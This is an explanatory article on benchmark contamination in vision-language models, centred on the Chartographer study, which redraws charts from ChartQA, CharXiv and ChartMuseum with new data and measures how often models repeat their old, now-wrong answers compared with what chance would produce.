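# Stale predictions as a sign of memorisation in multimodal benchmarks

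## Chart benchmarks and the worry that models have seen the answers

A stale prediction is a wrong answer that an AI model carries over from an earlier version of the same question. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for questions about charts. A model first answers a question about a published chart correctly. The researchers then redraw the chart with different data that changes the correct answer, and the model repeats its old one. The model may have been trained on the chart, or on the question with its answer, and be reproducing that answer without reading the new chart. It may instead have just failed to detect the change. The difference matters because people choose between models partly on test scores, and a model that had memorised the answers would score well on a chart test without reading any charts.

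Chart benchmarks test vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Usually, a visual encoder turns the image into a long series of numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the words of the question to write an answer piece by piece. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of this kind with about 460 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 360 million of them in the language model. This design is not specific to charts. The model gets no table of the underlying data, so it has to answer from the pixels, the question, and whatever its parameters hold from training.

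Answering a chart question can take several steps. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Which year has the most divergent opinions about Brazil's economy?" for a chart with two lines. To answer from the picture, a model has to find the gap between the lines in each year, compare the gaps, and name the year with the widest gap, 2015.

A chart question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of such items, each with a chart, a question and an accepted answer. A model's score is the share of items it gets right. Because "3$" and "3 dollars" are the same answer, many graders use a second language model to decide whether a reply matches the accepted one. Keeping the items fixed lets researchers compare this year's models with last year's, but it also means the answer to the Brazil question will be 2015 for as long as anyone uses the benchmark, and anyone can look it up.

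### Three benchmarks

ChartQA dates from March 2022. Masry and colleagues took its charts from four websites: the statistics portal Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Crowdworkers wrote 9,608 questions about 4,804 of the charts, and a language model generated another 23,111 from the short summaries that Statista publishes beside its charts.

ChartQA is now close to saturated, with scores so near the top that they barely distinguish models. On a sample of 150 ChartQA questions, Jiang and colleagues measured 94.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of ChartQA's creators have since built a harder replacement. In *ChartQAPro*, Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% on the old set and 55.81% on the new one. They say the old set is easier because it draws on few sources and its charts have numbers printed on the bars and lines,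 which remove most of the visual work.

CharXiv, released in 2024, contains 2,323 charts that Wang, Xia and colleagues chose by hand from scientific preprints posted between January 2020 and September 2023. Each chart has four descriptive questions, built from templates, on features such as axis labels and panel layout, and one reasoning question specific to that chart. For a chart of excess Google searches for "cough", "fever" and "sick", the reasoning question is which country shows a marked bounce shortly after April. People got 80.5% of the reasoning questions right, and GPT-4o, the best model at the time, got 47.1%. The team published the answers for 1,000 of the charts and kept the rest private to prevent leakage. Jiang and colleagues drew their CharXiv items from the public part.

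*ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed in May 2025, with 1,162 questions about 928 charts from 184 websites. Thirteen computer scientists wrote the questions without help from a language model. The charts include infographics and other unconventional designs, and every question has at least four possible answers, which limits lucky guesses. One question is "Which US city has the highest fraction of income used for rent?" The chart shows income as an orange bar and rent as a blue bar laid over it. A person can find the answer, New York, by looking for the city where blue covers nearly all the orange. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same answer by dividing rent by income for one city after another.

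Many ChartMuseum questions cannot be answered through arithmetic in this way. In a random sample of 50 questions that excluded purely textual ones, half required a visual comparison of sizes, heights, colours or positions. Tang and colleagues also tested how much performance on the benchmarks depends on seeing the chart. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet copy out the text printed on each chart, without knowing the question, and then answer from that text alone. It scored 74.1% on ChartQA this way, against 87.4% with the image, and 15.2% on ChartMuseum, against 61.3% with the image. People scored 93% on a sample of ChartMuseum, and the best model when the benchmark was released scored 63%.

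### How a chart gets into training data

Developers train vision-language models on huge collections of text and images, much of it from the open web, where the benchmarks are also available. Benchmark items can therefore end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Outsiders cannot check for it directly in most leading models because the developers do not release the data. Researchers have learned about the size of the problem mainly from open collections.

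Sometimes a test image appears in training data without its label or annotation. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, call this image-only leakage, and use full leakage for cases where the label or annotation is included. They searched seven well-known image collections, mostly of photographs, for test images that also appear in training sets, and found some in every collection. Identical copies mostly made up less than 3% of the test images, and near-identical ones made up as much as 7%. Wiedmann and colleagues compared three open training collections for vision-language models with the images of 66 public benchmarks, and found that between 2.15% and 3.05% of the images in those collections also appear in the benchmarks. Models retrained without the matching images scored 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points lower on average across eleven benchmarks, including ChartQA.

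In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found far higher overlaps, of up to 84.46%, between popular benchmarks and web-scale training sets. The figures are hard to compare because Yang's team gave the share of benchmark images with a match, while Wiedmann's gave the share of training images. The two teams also used different similarity measures, and Yang's set a looser threshold for a match (0.9 rather than 0.95). Such matching is probably even less reliable for charts, since two bar charts in Statista's house style can look almost alike but show entirely different data. Wiedmann and colleagues caution that a matching image does not prove that a sample is contaminated. A model trained on a chart without its question has no answer to repeat, although it may retain some trace of the chart's values.

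Training data can also include the question and its answer, with or without the picture. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) connects this to the stages of training. Developers commonly train the language model on text before teaching it to handle images, so a web page that lists benchmark questions can enter at the text stage. The Brazil question makes no sense without its chart, but a model can learn to associate its wording with "2015" from text alone. At the later stage, the training data can include the image, question and answer together. Wang's team kept some of the CharXiv answers private to prevent this, but that doesn't protect the answers that are already public.

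Training a model on charts like those in the test is milder than training it on the test itself, but the two look similar. Wang and colleagues point out that several open models were trained on ChartQA's official training set, which the benchmark's creators provided for that purpose. Its charts are separate from the test charts but come from the same four websites, so these models had a good deal of practice on similar charts.

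The remaining way a model could have seen the answers is through the article or web page that the chart came from, which requires no copy of the benchmark. ChartQA's machine-made questions are the clearest example. The language model that produced them first picked an answer from Statista's written summary and then wrote a question to fit, so the answer was already in the text of Statista's page before the benchmark existed. Something similar probably holds for many hand-written questions. Tang and colleagues remark that their annotators tended to ask about the "specific core messages that the chart aims to convey", which the text around a chart is likely to state. CharXiv ensures that no question requires a paper's caption, but the caption may still contain the answer.

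Yang and colleagues measured a version of this for general images. When a benchmark image closely matched a training image, they had GPT-4 judge whether the training image's caption revealed the answer to the benchmark question. In the worst pairing of benchmark and training set, the share was 33.13%. Models could still learn answers this way even if every copy of the benchmark were deleted from the training data. This is also hard to separate from general knowledge, because a model that learned a fact from a news story has learned something about the world as well as the answer to a test item.

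### Contamination and memorisation

Item memorisation means that a model produces an answer because this chart, or this question with its answer, was in its training data. A model can train on an item without retaining anything usable from it, so an item's presence in the training data doesn't show that the model memorised it. Song and colleagues' abstract conflates the two by describing contamination as "unintentional memorization of benchmark data during model training", although their formal definition requires only that the item appear in the data.

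The best evidence for this comes from models that handle only text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained language models from scratch and planted benchmark questions in the training text, repeating some 4 times and others up to 144 times. They held back another 10,000 questions for comparison. A model that had memorised the planted questions should do better on them than on the held-back ones.

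The size of this advantage depended on how much other text the model trained on. The Chinchilla rule recommends roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for each parameter. A model with 774 million parameters, trained by that rule, correctly answered 64.8% of the questions that had appeared four times in its training text and 49.2% of the held-back ones. In another run, the team inserted the questions early and then continued training a 124-million-parameter model on fresh text. After a further five times the recommended amount, the advantage was gone even for questions repeated 144 times. Similarly, four exposures raised the accuracy of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, by 17 points on average, but continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. Many current models train on well over ten times the Chinchilla amount.

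It is uncertain how far this carries over to charts. In the same experiments, larger models retained more than smaller ones given the same text, and models remembered items scattered throughout training better than items bunched together. A popular chart that dozens of websites repost is presumably closer to the scattered kind. When benchmark items enter during the final, image-handling stage of training, there is also little new material after them that could make the model forget them. Still, proof that a chart was in the training data would not show whether the model can reproduce the answer.

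### What one right answer leaves open

If a model answers the rent question with "New York", the grader marks it right, but the answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have compared the coloured bars, as a person would, or done the division, as Claude did. It may have ignored the chart and relied on the common knowledge that New York is an expensive place to rent. It may also have seen this exact question in training, or guessed.

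Averaging over a whole benchmark does not solve the problem, because a shortcut that works on one item can work on hundreds. Yang and colleagues cite a case from earlier work in which a vision-language model called Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without the pictures on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures. The language model it was built on scored 17.9%. Sphinx-X-MoE had learned to answer picture questions without seeing the pictures during its later training, but the score doesn't show whether it relied on leaked answers or good guessing habits.

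One response to this worry is to alter the test. Wang and colleagues did this with older chart benchmarks, writing new questions for the same charts in one trial and swapping in different charts of similar complexity in another. With new questions, the accuracy of the open model SPHINX V2 fell from 63.2% to 28.7%. That is a big drop, but the new questions may have been harder. The old answer also usually doesn't fit a new question, so nobody can tell whether the model would otherwise have given it.

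Jiang and colleagues instead keep the question and the chart's design and change only the data. On the rent chart, by the figures Claude read off, New Yorkers pay $3,450 out of an income of $3,552, and people in San Diego pay $2,495 out of $3,591. If the chart is redrawn with New York's rent at $1,500 and San Diego's at $3,500, and nothing else is changed, the right answer to the same question changes from New York to San Diego. A model can work this out by comparing the bars or dividing rent by income.

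## How charts are altered and how a stale prediction is scored

Jiang and colleagues needed thousands of altered charts, each with a known correct answer, so they built a mostly automated pipeline, also called Chartographer, that uses a language model and computer code. It turns the picture of a chart into a small program, changes the numbers that the program plots, and computes the new answer from those numbers.

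### From a picture to a program

The first step recovers the chart's data from its image. The team gave each chart to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked for a structured record of its categories, labels and values, and a Python function that draws the chart from that record. For the rent chart, the record would list each city with its income and rent, and the function would draw blue bars over orange ones. Separating the data from the design let the team later change one without the other. Running the function on the recovered data produces the reconstruction, which is the original chart redrawn with its data unchanged.

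A first attempt at such code often fails. *RealChart2Code* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models images of 1,016 complicated charts and asked for code that would reproduce them. GPT-5.1's code ran without errors for 71.2% of the charts, compared with 97.8% on ChartMimic, an older benchmark with simpler charts. Code that runs can also draw the wrong picture, so Chartographer automatically compares each reconstruction with the original. If they differ in ways that matter, GPT-5.2 revises the code, for up to five rounds. The pipeline then accepts the chart, rejects it or passes it to a person.

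Four of the paper's authors reviewed the charts. They first judged a trial batch of ChartMuseum charts independently and discussed their disagreements, then divided the full collection, with one reviewer per chart. They stepped in when the model could not fix its own mistakes, such as overlapping labels or a missing legend. A reconstruction had to keep the evidence needed to answer the question, but it could use a different font or leave out decoration.

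The team started with 335 charts and kept 321, which carry 440 questions:

| Benchmark | Charts selected | Charts kept | Questions | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 75 | 75 | 150 | 1,500 |
| CharXiv | 150 | 148 | 148 | 1,480 |
| ChartMuseum | 110 | 98 | 142 | 1,420 |
| Total | 335 | 321 | 440 | 4,400 |

The two lost CharXiv charts were so dense that nobody could recover their values from the pixels. Most of the twelve lost ChartMuseum charts had unusual designs that the plotting software could not easily reproduce, such as energy-flow diagrams with many interconnected paths. The results therefore provide little evidence about the densest and most unusual charts.

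### New data and new answers

For each chart that passed, GPT-5.2 wrote a generator, a function that takes the recovered data and returns different data with the same structure. The generator also takes a seed, a number that fixes its random choices so anyone can reproduce the chart. The team ran each generator with ten seeds and drew the results with the original drawing function, which gave ten variants per question.

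The generators had to change rankings, proportions or trends, not just add small random errors to the values. Because a single variant can change several of these at once, the team did not break down its results by type of change. Its headline rates therefore combine variants that look very different from the original with others that look much the same.

Another function computes the correct answer from the new data. For the rent chart, it would divide each city's rent by its income and return the city with the highest result. With the altered figures from the previous section, New Yorkers spend 42% of their income on rent and people in San Diego spend 97%, so the function would return San Diego. A separate function can edit the question if the new data would make it unanswerable, but it normally returns the question unchanged.

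Computing the answer this way lets the method tolerate misread values. If GPT-5.2 had misread San Diego's original rent of $2,495 as $2,945, the reconstruction would show the wrong rent, but the answers to the variants would still match their charts, because each chart and its answer come from the same data. A mistake in the answer function would be more serious, because the grader would mark correct replies wrong and count any that matched the model's old answer as stale predictions.

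### The reconstruction as a control

Redrawing a chart changes its fonts, colours and sharpness as well as its data, and any of these changes could make a model fail on a variant. The reconstruction helps separate these effects because it is also redrawn but keeps the original data.

The authors audited all 98 ChartMuseum reconstructions they had kept and their 142 questions. Every chart had minor differences in style, and none had a major flaw. All the questions were still answerable, and the auditors judged 138 about as difficult as before, two easier and two harder. The earlier review partly guaranteed this result, because reviewers had already used the same criteria to reject charts.

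The models' answers are a more independent check. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models, nine proprietary and six open. On ChartMuseum the models averaged 45.0% on the original charts and 44.9% on the reconstructions, so redrawing barely changed the overall difficulty. Many individual answers did change, however. Of the models' 959 correct answers on the original ChartMuseum charts, 215 (22%) became wrong when the same model saw the reconstruction, although the data had not changed. Another 213 answers went from wrong to right. On CharXiv, 17% of correct answers became wrong after redrawing, and on ChartQA 5% did.

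Some of this switching probably comes from the redrawing itself, since many benchmark images are low-resolution copies from the web, while the reconstructions are sharp. Some is random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Either way, a good number of the errors on variants would have happened without any change in the data.

This instability should add more to the noisy updates than to the stale predictions. The old answer is still correct on a reconstruction, so a model can fail there only by giving a different answer, whereas a stale prediction requires it to repeat the old one.

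The audit also doesn't establish that the variants are as easy as the originals. One ChartMuseum question asks when a line showing metals prices reaches its peak. The answer is May 2024 in the original chart. One variant moves the peak to December 2024, which has no label on the axis, so a model has to work out the month from the labels nearby. GPT-5.4 did so, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered November, which has a label.

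### Sorting the answers

For each chart, a model received the image, the question and an instruction to write a brief rationale followed by a final answer. It did not get the data, the code or the correct answer. Grading used only the final answer.

The three outcome categories apply only to questions that the model answered correctly on the original chart, because a model that failed there has no correct answer to carry over. For example, one CharXiv question asks how many steps separate two points on a staircase-shaped line. The correct answer for the original chart is 4, which GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gave. In one variant the correct answer is 6, so answering 6 would be a correct update. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 4 again, which is a stale prediction. GPT-5.4 answered 10 and GPT-5.4 mini answered 5. Both are noisy updates, meaning wrong answers that differ from the model's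 answer to the original.

To turn these categories into rates, let *D* be the set of all pairs (*i*, *j*) in which *i* is a question that the model got right on the original chart and *j* is one of its ten variants. For each pair, $\hat{y}^{o}_{i}$ is the model's answer to the original chart, $\hat{y}^{v}_{ij}$ is its answer to the variant, and $y^{v}_{ij}$ is the correct answer to the variant. The sign ≡ means that the grader accepts two answers as equivalent, and *n*(·) is the text of an answer after conversion to a standard format. The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The rates of correct updates (CU), stale predictions (SP) and noisy updates (NU) are then:

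$$\mathrm{CU} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(i,j)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}^{v}_{ij} \equiv y^{v}_{ij}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(i,j)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[n(\hat{y}^{v}_{ij}) = n(\hat{y}^{o}_{i}) \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}^{v}_{ij} \not\equiv y^{v}_{ij}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{NU} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(i,j)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[n(\hat{y}^{v}_{ij}) \neq n(\hat{y}^{o}_{i}) \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}^{v}_{ij} \not\equiv y^{v}_{ij}\right]$$

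Every pair meets exactly one of the three conditions, so the rates add up to 1.

GPT-5.4 answered 100 of the 142 ChartMuseum questions correctly on the original charts. Each of these questions has ten variants, so *D* contains 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.4 made 634 correct updates, 275 noisy updates and 91 stale predictions, so its stale rate is 9.1%. Its stale share of errors, the proportion of its 366 wrong answers that were stale predictions, is 25%.

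The 1,000 variants come in groups of ten that share a question and a design, so they are not independent tests. In principle, ten awkward questions could account for all 91 stale predictions. *D* also differs between models. GPT-4o got only 49 of the original questions right, so its rates are based on 490 variants of a smaller and probably easier set of questions.

Jiang and colleagues state that the categories describe a model's behaviour, not its cause. A model that had memorised "4" as the answer to the staircase question would produce a stale prediction, but so would one that miscounted the steps in the new chart as 4.

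### What the scoring rules leave in and out

Every variant has new data, but the correct answer sometimes stays the same. If San Diego's rent rises a little and New York's doesn't change, New York is still correct. Jiang and colleagues keep such variants in the count, so a model that repeats its old answer on one of them gets credit for a correct update, even if it didn't use the chart.

This makes the stale rate lower than the rate at which models repeat an answer that has become wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of GPT-5.4's 1,000 variants had kept their old answers. The 91 stale predictions would then all come from the other 800, a rate of 11.4%. A model that repeated its old answer every time would still score 20% correct updates.

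The same rule can also make "noisy update" a misleading name. One CharXiv question asks which of several lines lies furthest from a reference axis, and in one variant the correct answer is still the line labelled 0.13. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all chose that line on the original chart but switched to the line labelled 0.30 on the variant. Their answers count as noisy updates, although no update was needed.

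The scoring uses different tests for correctness and for repetition. To test correctness, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, and returns yes or no. Its instructions are to ignore differences in capitals and formatting, require the right name or category, and allow a close approximation when a value must be read off an axis.

Tang and colleagues also used a model as the judge for ChartMuseum. According to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching marks many correct answers from language models as wrong, and trained equivalence graders agree better with human judgements.

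The choice of judge made little difference. Jiang and colleagues had two other models regrade all 25,560 ChartMuseum answers, and any two of the three judges agreed on about 98%. The judges could still share mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have people check the grading independently.

An answer counts as a repeat, however, only if it exactly matches the old answer after both are converted to a standard format. An old answer given in new words is therefore scored as a noisy update. GPT-5.4 mini answered one question with "About 440 MW" and another with "calling and back pocket". Unless the conversion removes such differences, "440 MW" or "back pocket and calling" would not count as a repeat. The reported stale rates are therefore probably somewhat too low. The undercount may be small, since the prompt asks for a name or a number, and there are few ways to reword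 an answer like "New York". Nearly all the answers counted as stale are word-for-word repeats of the old answer.

Each chart goes to the model in a separate call, with no record of the other charts or of its earlier replies. This matters because language models tend to stick to their earlier answers when they can see them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it advice supposedly from another model and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with Gemma's choice, disagreed with it, or had its answer blanked out. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden, and 13.1% of the time when that choice was visible.

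The effect also appears with images. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), five models tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims when they could see the conversation so far, and they covered less of the image than when they saw each question on its own.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger effect in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* by swapping the image partway through an answer. They let a model reason about one picture, replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different correct answer, and added a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, a large open model, got 88.8% of the new pictures right when it started afresh and 34.1% when it continued from its old reasoning. When the request to look again came as a separate message from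 the user, accuracy was 85.4%.

Chartographer shows the original chart and the variant in separate calls, so the model has no access to its earlier reply. If both appeared in one conversation, many stale predictions might be copied from that reply and would reveal nothing about training. When GPT-5.4 repeats "New York" for a redrawn rent chart, the repetition has to come from what the model learned in training, from what the two prompts have in common, or from chance.

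## How often models repeat the old answer, and how often chance would produce it

Jiang and colleagues tested nine proprietary models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini; Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tested six open-source models, all small enough to run on a single graphics card: Gemma 4 E4B, InternVL3-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B, Pixtral-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

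The table gives results for variants of questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart. The averages weight every model equally. The last column is the average stale rate divided by the average overall error rate.

| Benchmark | Models | Correct updates | Noisy updates | Stale predictions | Range of stale rates | Stale share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 0.3–0.9% | 7% |
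| ChartQA | Open-source | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 0.9–4.0% | 16% |
| CharXiv | Proprietary | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% | 3.1–9.7% | 22% |
| CharXiv | Open-source | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% | 10.0–23.0% | 28% |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% | 6.1–13.5% | 22% |
| ChartMuseum | Open-source | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% | 9.4–27.0% | 27% |

When a model fails on a variant, it usually gives a new wrong answer (a noisy update) rather than repeating the old one (a stale prediction). This holds for every model on every benchmark.

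A model's stale rate on one benchmark poorly predicts its rate on another. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rate of all 15 models on ChartMuseum (6.1%) but the second-highest of the proprietary models on CharXiv (8.7%). The rate also depends heavily on how often a model is wrong, since a model that makes few errors has few chances to repeat the old answer. GPT-5.4 had the lowest stale rate on CharXiv (3.1%), mainly because it got only 15% of the variants wrong.

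The stale share of errors removes this effect and varies much less. On ChartMuseum it lies between 19% and 28% for 12 of the 15 models. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are lower, at about 15%, and LLaVA-OneVision is higher, at 41%. Without LLaVA-OneVision, the open-source group's share would be 23%, almost the same as the proprietary group's. Most of the difference between the two groups' stale rates therefore comes from the open-source models making more errors of every kind.

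### Later tests with newer models

There appears to be no published rerun of Chartographer on newer models. The closest later test is *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 24 models 687 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair come with the same question, but a small edit to one of them, such as adding a tiger's face to a crowded scene or turning a mirror in a laser-beam puzzle, changes the correct answer. The collapse rate is the share of pairs in which a model gave the same answer for both pictures, counting only pairs in which it got at least one right.

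GPT-4o had a collapse rate of 50.6%. The rate was 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 13.1% for its successor Claude Opus 4.7, 7.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.8% for GPT-5.5. Newer models generally repeat their earlier answers much less often on this test, though Grok 4.3, also from 2026, did so on 18.4% of pairs.

These figures are not directly comparable with the stale rates, because the pictures are mostly puzzles and the correct answer always changes. However, something close to a stale share of errors can be calculated from the published accuracies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both teams tested, got 28.7% of the single pictures right and both pictures right in 9.2% of the pairs, so it got exactly one right in 39.0% of the pairs. It gave the same answer twice in 25.5% of all pairs, which means about 65% of its errors in the half-solved pairs were repeats, compared with 25% of its errors on ChartMuseum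 variants.

Memorised answers can hardly explain so many repeats, because Zhu and colleagues generated three quarters of the pairs from their own templates. They caution that the collapse rate does not distinguish memorisation from language habits or perception errors.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LegendBench*, found a similar tendency to keep old answers on newly generated charts. They edited the legend, the key that links colours or symbols to names, and left the data unchanged. Models were considerably better at keeping an answer when the edit should not affect it than at changing the answer when it should.

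### What coincidence would produce

A model can repeat its old answer by chance. Suppose that a question has *k* plausible answers and that the new data change which one is right. The old answer is then one of *k* − 1 wrong answers. If the model picks among those at random, the probability that it picks the old one is

$$\frac{1}{k-1}$$

A model that picks at random among the wrong answers will repeat the old answer 25% of the time when there are five plausible answers and 50% of the time when there are three. For example, one ChartMuseum question asks which time-wasting activity takes up the longest stretch of a person's life. GPT-5.4 compared watching TV with video games and going to concerts, and answered "Watching TV". If new data make one of the other two correct, a model that chooses wrongly among these three can only give two answers, one of which is "Watching TV".

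Tang and colleagues required every ChartMuseum question to have at least four possible answers, which would keep this baseline at or below 33%. But a model may quickly rule out some of them, as GPT-5.4 did with the activities in other colours, and the baseline depends on how many remain.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use the same formula to estimate how often two models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong option by chance. Where questions have different numbers of options, they average the baselines:

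$$\sum_{k} \frac{p_k}{k-1}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of questions with *k* options. A few questions with short lists of answers can raise the average considerably. If a tenth of the questions in a benchmark have three plausible answers and the rest have twenty, the baseline is 9.7%, and the three-answer questions contribute about half of it.

Chance repeats are far rarer when the answer is a free numerical value. If the answer is a percentage read to the nearest whole number, there are about a hundred wrong values, and a random one would match the old answer about 1% of the time. Real misreadings tend to fall near the correct value, so a chance repeat is even less likely if the correct value has changed a lot. Chance repeats are more likely for counts, because the plausible range is short. On the staircase question from CharXiv, the correct number of steps changed from 4 to 6, and a model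 could easily reach 4 by missing two steps. A repeated "4" is much weaker evidence against coincidence than a repeated "37%".

Variants whose correct answer did not change also pull the stale share down, since none of the errors on them can be stale. If *u* is the share of a model's errors that fall on such variants, the share expected by chance is

$$\frac{1-u}{k-1}$$

With five plausible answers and a fifth of the errors on unchanged variants, chance would produce a stale share of 20%, not 25%. If the new data make each of the *k* answers equally likely to be correct, and the errors are spread evenly over the variants, then *u*, the share of errors on unchanged variants, is 1/*k*, and so is the stale share expected by chance.

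The observed shares on ChartMuseum, 22% for proprietary models and 27% for open-source ones, lie between the chance rates for five plausible answers (20%) and three (33%), so coincidence alone could produce averages of this size. Whether it did is unclear, because Jiang and colleagues do not report a chance baseline, how many plausible answers the questions have, or how many variants kept their old answer. If many of the questions have free numerical answers, chance would produce far fewer repeats than the models made.

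### Why an average baseline is not enough

The share of errors that are stale varies widely from question to question. Jiang and colleagues give separate rates for some CharXiv questions, combining all the proprietary models that got the original chart right. One question asks which panel of a figure has every bar of one kind shorter than its partner. The models answered 38% of the variants correctly, made noisy updates on 14% and stale predictions on 48%, so 77% of their errors were stale. On the staircase question, they made noisy updates on 70% of the variants and stale predictions on 3%, so only 4% of their errors were stale.

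The team closely studied 29 CharXiv questions. Noisy updates were the main kind of error on 26 of them and stale predictions on the other three. The team chose the questions partly for their high error rates, so these counts do not show how common each pattern is across the benchmark. They do suggest that a modest average can hide a few questions on which models usually repeat the old answer.

A share of 77% is well above the 50% that random choice would give with three plausible answers. But models do not choose wrong answers at random, because some are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues found that in one collection of test results, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 33% by chance. In another collection, they agreed on 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. If the biotic-resources panel, the original answer to the bar question, still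 looks right at a glance in most of the variants, models will keep choosing it whether or not they have seen the question before.

A better baseline would account for how likely models are to pick each wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects the flat 33% baseline for four-option questions because models favour options in certain positions. It instead shuffles the labels while preserving how often each model picks each wrong option. This works for answers labelled A to D, but not for charts, where "New York" may be a possible answer to only one question.

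The method in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) would adapt more easily. To judge whether two models share wrong answers unusually often, it first measures how often the wrong answers of all the other models coincide on the same question. For charts, one could take the models that got the original chart wrong and count how often their errors on a variant match the original's correct answer. Those models had no correct answer to carry over, so if they also answer "New York" whenever they misread the redrawn rent chart, New York is a common mistake even without memorisation. All 15 models answered every variant, so the data already exist. The comparison would be imperfect, since the models that fail on an original chart are generally weaker and may make different mistakes.

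Some experiments have found clearly more repetition than chance would produce. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen-3B, a small open model, counted things such as an animal's legs in ordinary pictures, and then in edited pictures with a different number. It counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures and gave the same number again for 131 of the edited ones. There are many possible wrong answers to a counting question, so chance would produce few such repeats. However, the old answer was also the usual number, so the model could have given it without having memorised the picture.

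### Failures with no change in the data

The calculations so far cover only wrong answers and test whether they match the old ones. But models that got an original chart right also failed on a reconstruction with the same data in 22% of cases on ChartMuseum, 17% on CharXiv and 5% on ChartQA.

The average failure rates on the variants were 49% for ChartMuseum, 38% for CharXiv and 10% for ChartQA. On all three benchmarks, redrawing a chart with the same data produced a little under half as many failures as redrawing it with new data. This comparison is rough because the reconstruction rates pool all the models' answers, while the variant rates are averages of each model's rate.

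Differences in style between the original charts and the redrawn ones explain little of the drop on the variants. Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only questions that a model had answered correctly on the reconstruction, which looks like the variants except for its data. Average accuracy on the ChartMuseum variants was then 52.8%, compared with 51.2% when they used questions the model had answered correctly on the original chart. The changes on the other two benchmarks were about as small.

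Even tiny changes to an image can change a model's answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels. GPT-4o changed its answer after 8% of the shifts, and it changed its answer at least once for 19% of the pictures. The team turned off the randomness in how models normally choose words, so the differences came mainly from the images.

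That random choice adds further instability. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025), models answered the same multiple-choice questions several times with different random seeds. Depending on the model, only 44% to 84% of the questions got the same answer every time. Between two of the runs, 380 to 1,018 of 9,161 answers went from right to wrong, and 371 to 975 went from wrong to right. The two kinds of change nearly cancel out, as they did on the ChartMuseum reconstructions.

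Unstable answers can also lower the stale rate. As a control, Zhu and colleagues made edits of similar size to parts of the picture that did not affect the answer. These changed 2% of the answers from Qwen3.6-Plus and 40% of those from GPT-5-mini, while edits that did affect the answer changed 96% and 81%. Because GPT-5-mini often changes its answer after irrelevant edits, some of its apparent updates are probably accidental. Similarly, a model that had memorised an answer but gave it only some of the time would have a lower stale rate than if it always gave that answer.

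### Lucky first answers

The analysis includes only questions that a model got right on the original chart, including some it got right by luck. A model that has memorised nothing could reliably work out the answers to 100 questions, whatever data the chart shows, and guess among four options on another 160. About 40 of the guesses would be right, so 140 questions would enter the analysis. On the reconstructions, the model would guess again on those 40 and get about 30 wrong, which is 21% of the 140. That is close to the 22% that real models got wrong on the ChartMuseum reconstructions.

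Each question has ten variants, so the 40 questions the model guessed correctly have 400. If the correct answer always changes, the model gets about 300 of these wrong, and about 100 of those errors repeat its old answer. Its stale rate is 100 out of 1,400, or 7.1%, and its stale share of errors is 33%. The proprietary models' stale rates on ChartMuseum range from 6.1% to 13.5%, so this model would fall near the low end of that range without having memorised an answer or failed to notice a change.

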